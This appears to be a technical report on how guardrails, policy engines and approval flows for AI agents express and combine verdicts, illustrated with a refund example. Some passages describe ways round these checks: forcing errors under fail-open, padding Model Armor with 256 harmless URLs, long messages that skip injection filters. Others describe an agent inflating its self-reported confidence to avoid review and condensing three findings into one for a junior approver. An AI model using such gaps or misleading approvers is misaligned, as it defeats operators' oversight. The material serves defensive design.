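But readable decisions were not always right. In one run, schema decoding raised the number of forbidden operations that Qwen3.5-9B let through from one to six, apparently because some of the unreadable replies had been wrong approvals. Qwen3.5-27B let none through but refused five or six legitimate requests per run. An operator who fixes the format of a guardrail's replies therefore has to retest its decisions. The researchers drafted the scenarios with AI help, and each scenario covered a single decision, so these rates don't carry over directly to a working shop.

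In that study, strict parsing at least made the failures countable. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example in which nothing registered as a failure. They tested two open guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Instead of waiting for a model to write its answer, their code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next piece of text, and counted the guardrail as blocking if "unsafe" scored higher.

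Comparing the probabilities of the two verdict words works only at the position where the verdict belongs. One of the models writes two line breaks before its verdict, and the code at first read the position of the first line break. Both words had almost no probability there, but one of two tiny numbers is nearly always larger, so the comparison still gave an answer. The resulting block rate was zero for a guardrail that Zhang and colleagues say "blocks almost everything".

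Zhang and colleagues found the mistake in their own research code, and it didn't affect a deployed product. But an adapter could easily contain the same mistake, and neither a fail-closed nor a fail-open setting would help, because both apply only after a component has detected an error. The researchers now record the combined probability of the two words and treat an average well below 1 as a format failure. An adapter could check the combined probability on each call and return an error if neither word was likely.

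### What failing closed or open costs

Once a component has noticed an error, the operator needs a rule for the tool call. Suppose that five checks run before each call, that each check works 99.9% of the time, and that a task takes 40 tool calls. One task then needs 200 evaluations. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one evaluation fails is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

so a fail-closed system interrupts about 18% of tasks. A fail-open system interrupts none, but the expected number of calls per task that miss at least one check is

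40 × (1 − 0.999⁵) ≈ 0.2,

or about one call in every five tasks. Nearly all of these calls still pass through the other four checks.

Real failures tend to cluster, and this changes the result a good deal. The figures below keep each check's availability at 99.9%.

| How the checks fail | Fail-closed: tasks interrupted | Fail-open: calls per task missing a check |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on each evaluation | 18% | 0.2 |
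| Each in its own outages, which last much longer than a task | 0.5% | 0.2, but concentrated in a few tasks where every call misses a check |
| All five together, in outages that last much longer than a task | 0.1% | 0.04, and these calls miss **all five** checks |

The 18% is therefore close to a worst case for fail-closed. It is also the easiest case to improve, because retrying each failed evaluation once cuts the share of interrupted tasks to about 0.02% if the failures are independent. A quick retry doesn't help during an outage. For fail-open, the worse case is a shared outage, which is rare but leaves some calls with no check at all. Five checks from five vendors can still share an outage if they all run behind one gateway.

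Whether 18% is too much depends on what the missing checks would have caught. Suppose each check objects to one call in a thousand that every other check would allow. Over 5,000 tasks with independent failures, a fail-open system would skip about 1,000 evaluations and let through roughly one call that should have been stopped. A fail-closed system would prevent that call but interrupt about 900 tasks. If the call is a $900 refund, failing closed is worthwhile only if each interruption costs less than about a dollar. If the call deletes a customer database, preventing it is worth the 900 interruptions.

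This calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker who can cause them chooses which calls go unchecked. A GitHub advisory describes clients that could force invalid requests to an authorization service and so bypass it if the operator had chosen fail-open.

### Choosing for each tool

Fail-closed is the better choice when an action is costly or hard to undo, when no other check covers the same risk, or when the agent or an outsider could trigger the error. Fail-open is defensible when the action is easy to reverse and other checks remain, or when stopping would itself do harm. For example, a shop may reasonably let its agent keep answering "Where is my parcel?" while a tone classifier is down. Even lookups can do harm, though, because an agent can disclose whatever it reads.

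An interruption can also leave work half done. If an error stops the agent after it pays a refund but before it marks the order as refunded, the next agent to handle the complaint may pay again. A fail-closed system needs a way to resume or undo such tasks.

Most tasks mix both kinds of call, so a single setting for the whole agent is rarely best. If two of the 40 calls move money and the operator fails closed only on those, the share of interrupted tasks falls from 18% to about 1%. In Claude Code, an operator can do this by limiting a hook to particular tools and setting `onFailure` for that hook.

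Handing the decision to a person avoids both extremes. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a session starts in Manual mode if auto mode isn't available. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. This suits a programmer at a keyboard, but an agent that processes refunds overnight may have nobody to ask.

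### Errors that look like denials

A system that fails closed blocks the action when a check can't reach a decision, but it doesn't have to call the verdict a deny. Many products do so anyway. Higress, for example, defaults to returning a 403, the usual status for a refusal, when it can't reach the authorization service. In *Support for custom error code when extAuth fails*, luvk1412 (2025), a user of Envoy's gateway product, described monitoring that counts 5xx replies as downtime and 4xx replies as normal service. When the authorization server went down, the gateway returned 403s, so the monitoring counted the outage as normal service.

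The same confusion affects others in the shop. An analyst who sees refusals triple may conclude that fraud is rising or that a rule is too strict. The agent may tell the customer that the refund isn't allowed, instead of asking them to wait ten minutes. It may also look for a way around a rule that never applied.

Claude Code's auto mode can deny a tool call even when its classifier returns no verdict. Anthropic uses the event name `PermissionDenied` both for these cases and for calls the classifier rejected, so a script that counts events by name will overstate the number of classifier rejections.

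Envoy's `denied` counter records refusals by the authorization service, and its `error` counter records failures to contact that service. A third counter, `failure_mode_allowed`, records requests that Envoy let through despite an error because the operator had chosen fail-open. An operator can therefore tell an outage from a wave of refusals and see how many requests went ahead without a decision.

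If the operator turns on a second setting, `failure_mode_allow_header_add`, Higress marks every request that it forwards after a failed check. The shop's refund service could then pay a marked request for $9 without asking and hold a marked request for $900 until the check is working again.

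## Abstain: when a check has no opinion

A check abstains when it works as designed but gives no opinion on the action. This differs from a deny, which is a decision against the action, and from an error, which means something is broken. The operator may still want an opinion, and how to get one depends on why the check abstained.

| Why the check has no opinion | In the refund example | How to get an opinion |
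|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The policy engine has rules for database queries but none for refunds | Write a rule |
| The operator switched the check off | The shop disabled its privacy filter for the refund tool | Switch it back on |
| The check can't inspect this kind of input | The customer attached a photo, and the guardrail reads only text | Add a check that reads images |
| The score falls between two thresholds | A classifier finds the customer's note slightly suspicious | Ask a person or a second classifier |
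| A hook finishes without output | The hook's script covers only file deletions | Extend the script |

Designers disagree about where abstention ends and error begins. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for verifying the claims of financial agents, returns ABSTAIN if none of its checks applies, but also if a required check can't finish, which is an error in this report's terms. An operator who sees ABSTAIN doesn't know whether to write a rule or repair a check. *Bounded Loops* (2026) is stricter and lets a check return INCAPACITY only if the request it receives is malformed or a file it depends on is missing or unreadable. If the agent submits an empty file, the check must still return PASS or REJECT, because otherwise an agent could avoid rejection by producing nothing.

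### "Nothing found" and "did not look"

When a guardrail reads a refund note and detects no planted instructions, its empty list of problems is a finding. The list is also empty if the guardrail never read the note, so an API that returns only the list gives the same reply in both cases.

Google has changed how Model Armor reports text that is too long for its prompt injection filter. An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave the filter a limit of 2,000 tokens (about 8,000 characters) and said that detection was less accurate on longer text, "but no error is returned". According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, a 2025 update introduced a separate value for text that exceeds the limit without a match. The current documentation gives a limit of 65,536 tokens and calls the value `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`. If the filter finds an attack in an overlong text, it still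 returns `MATCH_FOUND`, which makes sense because a partial scan can detect an attack but can't rule one out.

A receiver can still miss the difference. The overall result, `filterMatchState`, is either a match or no match, and a separate field, `invocationResult`, shows whether all the filters ran. If one filter skips a long message and the others find nothing, the documented values give this reply:

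```
{ "filterMatchState": "NO_MATCH_FOUND",
  "invocationResult": "PARTIAL" }
```

A program that reads only the first field will treat the message as clean. `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` also covers both abstentions and errors, so a receiver has to read the accompanying message to tell them apart. Google Cloud's API reference attributes it to server faults and permission problems, while the page on limits uses it for overlong text.

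Other gaps are harder to see, because a normal answer from the model doesn't prove that anything checked it. Model Armor scans only the first 256 web addresses in a message, so an attacker could put 256 harmless ones before a malicious one, and Google's page on limits lists no skip value for the rest. According to Google Cloud, all but one of Model Armor's integrations with other Google services scan only text, so they would ignore a photo of the damaged order. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* says that Vertex AI can carry on without screening if Model Armor is unavailable.

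LiteLLM blocks a request by default if it can't submit an attachment for scanning, such as a file over 4 MB. It returns status 400, the same status it uses when Model Armor finds something in an attachment, so only the error text distinguishes the two cases.

Abstentions also distort statistics. Suppose a shop's agent makes 1,000 refund calls, and a check abstains on 400 of them and finds 30 violations in the other 600. The violation rate is 3% if the shop counts the abstentions as compliant, 43% if it counts them as violations, and 5% if it leaves them out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends leaving them out, and its software marks every verdict as evaluated or not. But 5% is a fair estimate for all 1,000 calls only if the skipped calls resemble the rest, and they don't if attackers write long messages to get past the filter. The shop should report the share of calls it evaluated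 (60%) next to the violation rate.

### NotApplicable in XACML

XACML has a separate result for abstention, NotApplicable. The standards body OASIS is drafting a more general successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which keeps this result. For example, the rule "deny refunds over $500" returns Deny for a $900 refund. For a $400 refund it returns NotApplicable, because forbidding large refunds doesn't authorize small ones.

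If the shop writes the limit as a permission instead ("permit refunds under $500"), the $900 refund gets NotApplicable, just as it would if the shop had no refund rule. A decision point can list the policies that applied, but the draft requires this list to be empty whenever the result is NotApplicable. The receiver therefore can't tell whether the refund exceeded a limit or the shop had no rule for refunds.

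The draft is inconsistent about what an enforcement point should do after NotApplicable. In one place it calls a basic enforcement point's behaviour "undefined", but its security advice requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. Practice has varied since at least 2012, when a participant in the OASIS mailing-list exchange *XACML 3.0 Obligations* explained that some systems deny access on NotApplicable and others ask a different decision point.

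Some web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, and the draft strongly advises against this in open systems. The same web address can be written in several ways, such as `/refunds` or `/%72efunds`. A rule that forbids the first spelling may not match the second, and a server that treats NotApplicable as Permit would then let the request through.

OASIS recommends adding a catch-all policy that returns Deny when nothing else applies. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, a guide to a commercial XACML editor, describes a setting that hides both NotApplicable and Indeterminate, so the client receives only Permit or Deny. This protects clients that don't handle the other two results properly, but it also hides missing rules from the operator.

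### Undefined results in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that other programs often query over HTTP. Suppose the shop gives it one rule:

```
allow if input.amount < 500
```

For a $400 refund, OPA returns status 200 and `{"result": true}`. For a $900 refund, the rule has no value, which OPA calls undefined. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* documents the reply as status 200 with this body:

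```
{}
```

A careless client might handle the reply like this:

```
reply = ask_opa(refund)
if reply.get("result") is False:
    refuse(refund)
else:
    pay(refund)
```

The reply has no `result`, so the comparison with `False` doesn't match and the client pays the $900 refund. If the programmer had written "pay if the result is true, otherwise refuse", the client would have refused the refund on the same reply.

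OPA also returns status 200 without a `result` if the client asks for a rule that doesn't exist, for example because of a typo. Testing for an empty body isn't reliable either, because a reply can contain a `decision_id` but no result, as in an OPA log from June 2025 posted by the developer Robinyo. OPA's older webhook interface returns a 404 for an undefined result, which a programmer could mistake for a wrong address.

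An error can look like an abstention. According to Styra's *Preview API*, a failure in one of OPA's built-in functions evaluates to undefined unless the client asks for strict handling. So a rule that fails while parsing a date can produce the same reply as a rule that doesn't apply.

The usual remedy is a default value:

```
default allow := false
```

The $900 refund now gets `{"result": false}`, and a missing `result` suggests a wrong address or a policy that nobody loaded. But a failed built-in function now also returns `false`, so the error looks like a deny.

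### Default deny in Cedar

Cedar avoids the problem by having no abstention, and returns Deny if no policy is satisfied. Its documentation gives a good reason, which is that only a `permit` can grant access, so people reading the policies only have to understand what is written, not what is missing. The drawback is the ambiguity that divided Ruth and Owen over vendor B's DENY.

The engine denies by default, but an organization can easily override that with a broad policy. Keycard, an access-control service that follows Cedar's rules, comes with a policy that lets every authenticated user reach every resource until the customer changes it.

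Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets individual checks abstain but similarly defaults to denying a request if all of them do. According to Kubernetes' *Webhook Mode*, an outside check with no opinion returns `allowed: false`, and other checks may still allow the request. To refuse outright, the check adds `denied: true`. A program that reads only `allowed` would therefore treat every abstention as a refusal.

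### Scores between thresholds

A classifier returns a score, and someone has to decide which scores lead to which verdict. A single threshold leaves no room to abstain. For example, Model Armor's filter for harmful content reports a match if its confidence reaches the level the operator chose, and `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if it is lower. With two thresholds, a classifier can report a match above the upper one, report no match below the lower one, and abstain in between.

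The right thresholds depend on what the scores mean. In this invented example, vendors D and E each sell a classifier that looks for planted instructions in customers' notes, and both classifiers score the note on a $900 refund 0.6.

Vendor D tested its classifier on the shop's own traffic. Of the notes that scored 0.6, 60% contained planted instructions. Vendor E found the same 60%, but on a test set in which half of all notes were attacks. In the shop, only one note in 100 is. A score of 0.6 on vendor E's test set means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The odds of an attack in the shop, before anyone looks at the score, are 1 to 99. If attacks and ordinary notes otherwise resemble those in the test set, the odds for this note are

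1.5 × 1/99 ≈ 0.015,

which is a probability of about 1.5%.

Suppose that paying a fraudulent refund costs the shop $900, refusing a genuine one costs $150 in lost business, and a review by a person costs $20 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

| Score of 0.6 from | Chance of an attack | Pay | Refuse | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor D | 60% | $540 | $60 | **$20** |
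| Vendor E | 1.5% | **$13** | $148 | $20 |

The shop should send the note to a person if the score came from vendor D and pay the refund if it came from vendor E. At these costs, vendor D's classifier should abstain on scores between 0.02 and 0.87, and vendor E's on scores between 0.69 and 0.998. If the shop used vendor D's thresholds for both vendors, it would refuse notes that vendor E scored at 0.9, although only about 8% of them would be attacks.

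A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 60% of the items it scores at 0.6 are positive. Calibrating both products on the shop's traffic would let the shop use one pair of thresholds, but it wouldn't make either product better at spotting attacks. A classifier that scored every note at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated in this shop but couldn't distinguish attacks from other notes.

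Calibration varies a lot between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the average gap between language models' confidence and their accuracy when moderating content ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gap was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, which it tended to flag wrongly. OLMo had the smallest overall gap but missed more harmful content than any other model, so a buyer who compared only calibration would have picked a poor detector.

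Abstention also can't catch mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, made substantially more of them than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. A team that reviews only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 won't see those mistakes.

### No objection or no permission?

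A receiver can treat an abstention as "no objection" and let the action continue, or as "no permission" and stop it. Letting it continue makes sense when the check can only veto, because the action doesn't need that check's approval. If the check's job is to grant authority, an abstention leaves the agent without the authority to act, so it makes sense to stop the action.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes four veto checks that each return `allow` or `reject`. The tool call runs if none rejects it. Since there is no third value, a check that covers only cancellations has to return `allow` for a refund. That `allow` means only "no objection", and a receiver that treated it as authorization would approve the refund based on a check that doesn't cover refunds.

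The coding agent Crush distinguishes between approval and having no objection. If a hook returns `allow`, Crush treats this as approval and doesn't ask the user. If the hook returns nothing, Crush follows its normal permission process. A hook author who merely has no objection should therefore have the hook return nothing.

Reading every abstention as "no permission" would stop nearly everything, because a content guardrail has nothing to report on most messages. Even for checks that grant authority, the safety benefit of this reading varies. *LEANGUARD* (2026) refuses any call that its policy doesn't permit. When its rules were applied to recorded runs of unguarded customer service agents, 312 calls failed as invalid. Almost all refusals of this type on that benchmark were for tools on the customer's own device, which no permit covered. Only 33 of the calls that the policy would have denied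 had changed anything, and all 33 broke some other kind of rule.

The stronger argument for "no permission" is that its failures are easier to notice. Suppose a programmer renames the tool `refund` to `issue_refund` and forgets to update the rules. If the rules grant authority, all refunds stop and customers soon complain. If the rules can only veto, the spending limit no longer matches the tool's name, and refunds of any size go through without complaint.

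Suppose vendor B has no rule for refunds like the $900 one in the opening example. If the shop relies on vendor B to authorize refunds, Ruth's integration should hold this one, though she is wrong that a spending limit stopped it. If the shop uses vendor B only to veto database queries, Owen is right that vendor B has no objection, but that doesn't authorize the refund. Vendor A only screens content, and vendor C's hook returned nothing, so Owen's integration should pay only if the shop has given the agent permission somewhere else, for example through a payment account with its own limit.

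Owen's reading will also cause a problem if the shop later adds a policy that permits refunds under $500. Vendor B will still answer a $900 request with DENY and an empty list of policies, and Owen's integration will still pay because it ignores any DENY with an empty list. For the limit to work with his integration, the shop would have to write it as a `forbid`, so that vendor B's reply names the policy that stopped the refund.

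## Approval, warning and rewriting: verdicts between allow and deny

A shop may want a manager to review a $900 refund before it goes out, or want the agent to pay only part of it. Allow and deny don't cover either case. Three other verdicts, approval, warning and rewriting, cover most such cases, and each requires the receiver to do more than run or stop the call.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the receiver must do |
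|---|---|---|
| Escalate | The action waits until a person or another authority decides | Hold the call, put the question to someone entitled to answer, and act on the answer |
| Warn | The action may run, but somebody should know about a concern | Run the call and deliver the message to the user, the agent or a log |
| Transform | The action may run only in a changed form | Run the changed call, never the original, and tell the agent what changed |

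### A receiver that knows only allow and deny

Integration code often has one branch for allow, one for deny and a retry for errors. If it receives a new kind of verdict, it has to handle it as one of those three.

| Verdict | Read as allow | Read as deny | Read as an error to retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | The $900 goes out and no manager sees it | The customer hears "no", although the manager might have agreed | Each retry may open another approval request |
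| Warn | The refund goes out and nobody reads the message | A permitted refund stops | The same warning comes back each time |
| Transform | The original $900 goes out | The customer gets nothing, although $500 was acceptable | The same rewrite comes back each time |

Retrying an escalation can do more damage than the table shows. A manager who finds four identical requests may approve two of them, and the customer gets $1,800. If the receiver fails open after its last retry, it pays the refund before the manager has decided.

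Only the deny column never runs an action that nobody authorized. It still costs the shop good refunds.

### Requesting approval after a denial

McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, proposes a way to escalate that an old receiver will safely read as a deny. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind AuthZEN, announced it as a working group draft in June. For the $900 refund, the procedure runs like this:

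1. The shop's gateway asks the decision point whether the agent may issue the refund. The decision point answers `"decision": false` and adds an `access_request` object. The reply also contains a deadline for asking and an identifier or signed token that ties any request to this particular denial.
2. The gateway sends an access request to the approval service, repeating the details of the refund along with the identifier or token.
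3. The service returns a task handle, which the gateway can store while it waits. The gateway can restart, or pass the handle to another process, without losing the request.
4. A manager approves, and the task's status changes from `pending` to `approved`. The gateway finds out by polling or from a callback.
5. The gateway submits the refund to the decision point a second time, with the approval attached. The decision point applies its current policy and may still refuse.

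The refund runs only if step 5 returns `true`. McGuinness explains this requirement by describing what many companies do now. When an agent gets stuck, somebody clicks "approve" in a Slack channel and an engineer widens an allowlist. Nobody checks the approval again when the agent acts, and the exception stays in place afterwards.

The draft also covers the duplicate requests described above. If the gateway attaches the same key to a repeated submission, the service should return the existing task instead of opening a new one. If the decision point refuses in step 5, it can include a `next_action` of `request`, `retry` or `none`. For example, an expired approval calls for a new request, while a refusal under current policy means the agent should stop.

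An approval covers only the details that the decision point ties it to, and these may not include the amount. AuthZEN describes a call by its subject, action, resource and context (any other facts). By default, an approval covers the same subject, action and resource as the denied call, plus any context fields the decision point lists as relevant. If the shop puts the amount in the context and the decision point doesn't list it, an approval for a $90 refund also covers a $900 refund on the same order. Only a separate rule about amounts would then stop the larger refund. The shop can avoid this by recording the amount as a property of the action, because the comparison always includes action properties.

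The draft doesn't specify how a manager finds and answers requests, so two products that follow it still need custom work for that part. McGuinness says the design's edges "still need to be battle-tested".

### Prompts in agent runtimes

Software that runs an agent on a user's own computer usually has a simpler arrangement. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime whose permission check returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. On PROMPT, the runtime asks its host application for confirmation. If the application agrees, the runtime adds the call to the list of calls to run; if the application refuses, the runtime sends the model a "cancelled" message telling it not to try the same thing another way.

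Agentao's published algorithm doesn't check policy again after the user confirms a call, and it collects all the answers for a batch of calls before it runs any of them. A user could confirm a refund, spend an hour on the next question, and have the refund go out based on an hour-old decision. This hardly matters for a programmer who answers in seconds, but it matters more if the application forwards the question to a manager.

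Jin and colleagues give the example of a support agent that drafts replies to customers. The text says that the policy may send a reply, ask a person to confirm it, or refuse, but the formula has only two outcomes: ALLOW if the confidence is at least 0.9, and DENY otherwise. A program written from the formula would discard a reply with a confidence of 0.8, even if the shop wanted a person to read it. The model also supplies the confidence value, so a model that overstates its confidence avoids review altogether.

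### Who approves, and what happens if nobody does

McGuinness requires the approval service to check that the approver was entitled to approve the request, including under any rules against self-approval. A risk engine or another language model can also resolve a request, and its approval produces the same `approved` status as a person's. A company that promises its customers human review has to enforce that in the approval service, because the status doesn't show whether a person approved.

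The information an agent presents can also mislead a qualified approver. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case from property insurance. A parser finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, but an agent reduces them to "one material issue" and recommends accepting the risk. A junior underwriter approves from that summary. The software lets junior staff approve, but the company's rules require a senior signature for a property worth $8.2 million. The proposed controller would therefore send the case to a senior underwriter and keep the three original findings separate from the agent's summary.

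McGuinness warns that agents can produce more denials than people can review, and suggests approving low-risk requests automatically or granting broader approvals. In one of the draft's examples, an agent asks to use one search tool for customer records and receives access to that class of tools for seven days. This is reasonable for searches, but a similar approval for the refund tool would let the agent issue every refund that week without the manager's approval, unless it also limited the amount.

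If nobody answers, the request expires and the gateway must not treat it as approved. The draft separates `expired` from `denied`, `cancelled` and `failed`, which is useful because an unanswered request needs different handling from a refused one. An adapter that turns all four into "deny" hides whether the manager refused the refund or never answered.

Some agents run when nobody is available to ask. For a scheduled overnight job, Jin and colleagues have the operator decide in advance which tools the agent can use, and the run fails visibly if the agent can't finish within those limits. A shop could similarly let its overnight agent pay refunds under $100 and leave the rest until morning.

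### When the facts change after an approval

Approvals can take hours or days, and the case may change in the meantime. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims under $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given but no longer justifies the payment.

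Their remedy separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is permission to act now. The controller records every fact and rule version that the decision used. If one of them changes, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again. Reversing the change doesn't restore the old allowance. The component that makes the payment checks the allowance immediately before acting, and the system must not admit any new event between that check and the payment.

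Bhadane and colleagues tested this on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a planted failure and 15 without. They compared their controller with one that checks each action only once.

| Result | Checks once | Checks again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals later invalidated, and noticed (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out (of 23) | 15 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |
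| Clean cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |

The comparison is weak evidence of how much better the controller is than existing products. The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and they designed the baseline so that it could not detect a change. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check at payment time would catch many of the same changes. Step 5 of the AuthZEN draft is such a check, and it would catch the $7,200 claim. The result on human workload is still informative, because nearly three times as many actions went to a person even in a small scripted test.

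The two designs differ when a fact that the policy doesn't check changes. Suppose a manager approves the $900 refund after seeing a photo of a broken lamp, and the warehouse then reports that the returned lamp is intact. A policy that checks only the amount and the approval will still allow the refund. Bhadane and colleagues' controller would stop it if somebody had listed the damage report among the facts behind the approval. Otherwise, the controller would also allow the refund based on the outdated approval.

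Rechecking can't help once the payment has been sent. In one of the 15 cases, the facts changed after a valid final check but before the outside provider completed the action, and the system could only compensate for it afterwards.

### A refund cut from $900 to $500

Suppose the policy engine answers the $900 request by reducing it to $500. The agent didn't ask for a $500 refund, so this isn't a plain allow. It isn't a refusal either, since money may go out. The engine has permitted a different call from the one it received, and the form of its reply determines what happens if the receiver misses the change. One vendor might send this:

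```
{ "decision": "ALLOW",
  "arguments": { "order": 118, "amount": 500 } }
```

A receiver that reads only `decision` runs the call it already has and pays $900. No check permitted that payment, yet the log contains an ALLOW for it. Another vendor might express the same policy as a refusal with a suggestion:

```
{ "decision": "DENY",
  "suggested_arguments": { "order": 118, "amount": 500 } }
```

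The same receiver now issues no refund. A receiver that supports the suggestion can pass it to the agent, which may submit a $500 refund as a new call with its own verdicts. This takes an extra round, and the shop still needs its cap on the total refunded for each order.

In both versions, the agent has to learn about the change. If the refund tool returns only "refund complete", the agent will probably tell the customer to expect $900.

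Rewriting can also undo an approval, as when a manager approves a $900 refund and another check then cuts it to $500. The AuthZEN draft's default comparison requires equal values, so an approval tied to the amount doesn't cover the $500 refund unless somebody recorded a wider scope, though most people would say it does. Checks that ran on the $900 call haven't run on the $500 one either, so the order in which rewrites run matters.

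### Duties attached to a permit

XACML has long had a way to attach conditions to a decision. In the 2024 OASIS draft of version 4.0, a decision can include obligations, which are binding, and advice, which the enforcement point may ignore. When a Permit includes obligations, the enforcement point may let the action run only if it recognizes all of them and can and will carry them out. The refund could then be a Permit with the obligation "change the amount to $500", and a gateway that did not recognize this obligation would have to hold the refund.

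The draft standardizes only the format for conveying obligations. It notes that XACML 3.0 has no standard definitions of the obligations, so whoever writes the policy has to agree on them with whoever runs the enforcement point. An enforcement point that can't fulfil an obligation follows its configured bias, so one that favours access could still let the action through.

The wording is odd for refusals, because an enforcement point "shall deny" only if it can carry out the attached duties. If a gateway must email the customer about a refused refund and can't, the literal wording doesn't require it to refuse the refund. The sensible reading is that the gateway refuses anyway and reports the failed email.

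The rule for permits has had critics since 2004, when Humenn posted *Obligations rear their ugly head* to the XACML mailing list. He described a policy that lets a doctor see a patient's records only if the patient is sent an email. If the mail server broke, a surgeon could not see the patient's X-ray. Humenn added that an administrator could attach such an obligation without considering all the enforcement points that already relied on the policy.

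A reply in the *Obligations rear their ugly head* thread gave the example of a permit that requires encryption. If the enforcement point doesn't recognize the encryption method and sends the data anyway, the data goes out unencrypted and nobody knows. The reply suggested calling this an error at the enforcement point, since the decision itself is still a permit. An operator could then see that the gateway, not the policy, needs an update.

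XACML 3.0 later added advice, for duties that a policy's author wants but doesn't require. In a 2012 exchange on an OASIS mailing list, a participant recommended either using advice for the email problem or defining the obligation as queuing the email, which an enforcement point can do while the mail server is down.

### Verdicts that a receiver has never seen

XACML's rule suggests that, in general, a receiver should not run an action if it doesn't understand the verdict. This works well for escalate and transform, which are meant to keep the original call from running, but badly for warn. Suppose vendor B starts returning `WARN` for 5% of the refunds that it used to allow. Every shop with older code would start blocking those refunds on the day of the update, although vendor B meant to stop none of them.

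If new verdict types often break old clients, vendors will hesitate to add them, and some operators will change their code to treat unknown verdicts as allow. When vendor B introduces `ESCALATE` a month later, those operators will pay refunds that were supposed to wait for a manager.

Vendors can avoid most of this by building new verdicts out of allow and deny. Every reply would contain one of those two, which any receiver can follow, and the new information would go in a separate field.

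| New verdict | Plain decision | Extra field | What an old receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Deny | Where to request approval | Refuses, and nobody asks the manager |
| Warn | Allow | The message | Pays, and nobody reads the message |
| Transform | Deny | The acceptable arguments | Refuses, and the agent doesn't learn that $500 would pass |

Whether the plain decision is allow or deny matters because many programs ignore fields they don't recognize. The AuthZEN draft requires them to ignore unrecognized added fields, except that an unknown task status or completion mode counts as "not approved". A condition attached to an allow therefore works only if the receiver already follows XACML's rule. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose that a policy engine for agents return a decision and a set of obligations, which can include human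 approval. If the decision is allow and the approval requirement is in the obligations, a receiver that reads only the decision pays the $900.

This arrangement has a drawback for warnings that matter. Bhadane and colleagues' `monitor` verdict permits an action only if it is observed and somebody can reverse it or compensate for it. An old receiver that treats `monitor` as allow will run the action with nobody watching. If the observation is essential, the plain decision has to be deny. The receiver could also send the decision point a list of the verdicts it supports in advance, so that the decision point can choose one the receiver will handle correctly.

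Deny isn't always the safe choice, because stopping an action can do more harm than allowing a wrong one, as in Humenn's example of the surgeon. The AuthZEN draft lets a requester mark a request as an emergency to ask for a faster route, but this doesn't override the denial. A hospital would need a rule, written beforehand, that opens the records immediately, notifies whoever is responsible and requires somebody to review the access afterwards.

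## How several verdicts are combined into one

One check may permit a $900 refund while a second gives no opinion and a third times out, but the shop must either pay the refund or not. A combining rule turns the separate verdicts into one. XACML defines combining rules for the policies inside a single decision point, but a gateway can apply the same rules to verdicts from different vendors.

### XACML's combining rules

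XACML has four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (an error prevented a conclusion). A policy writer chooses a combining rule by name, and OASIS keeps the main names in its 2026 draft.

| Combining rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any Deny beats any Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Any Permit beats any Deny |
| First-applicable | The first result in the author's list that isn't NotApplicable |
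| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any check permits, otherwise Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny if any check denies, otherwise Permit |

If neither check fails, the first four rules combine two checks as follows:

| First check | Second check | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
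| Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | **Deny** |

Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit outweighs any number of Denies, so the rule is less strict than its name suggests. It is strict only in that abstentions and errors can never produce a Permit. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy so that the decision point returns either Permit or Deny.

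A shop that wants to issue a refund only when two checks both approve it has to nest the combining rules. It can wrap each check in deny-unless-permit, which turns any result other than Permit into Deny, and then combine the two results with deny-overrides.

### Why version 3.0 split Indeterminate

XACML 2.0 treated errors differently depending on how the author grouped rules into policies. *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2009) gives an example with two rules that can only permit. One permits the request and the other fails. If both rules are in the same policy, deny-overrides returns Permit. If they are in separate policies, one policy returns Permit, the other returns Indeterminate, and deny-overrides combines them into Deny.

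The XACML working group debated such cases in October 2008. Rissanen (2008), in *Combining algorithm combining orders*, objected that permit-overrides returned Deny when it received a Deny and an Indeterminate, even though the failed policy might have returned a Permit, which would have overridden the Deny. Daniel Engovatov replied that some users want a Permit only if somebody explicitly permits the request and a Deny in every other case, including when a check times out.

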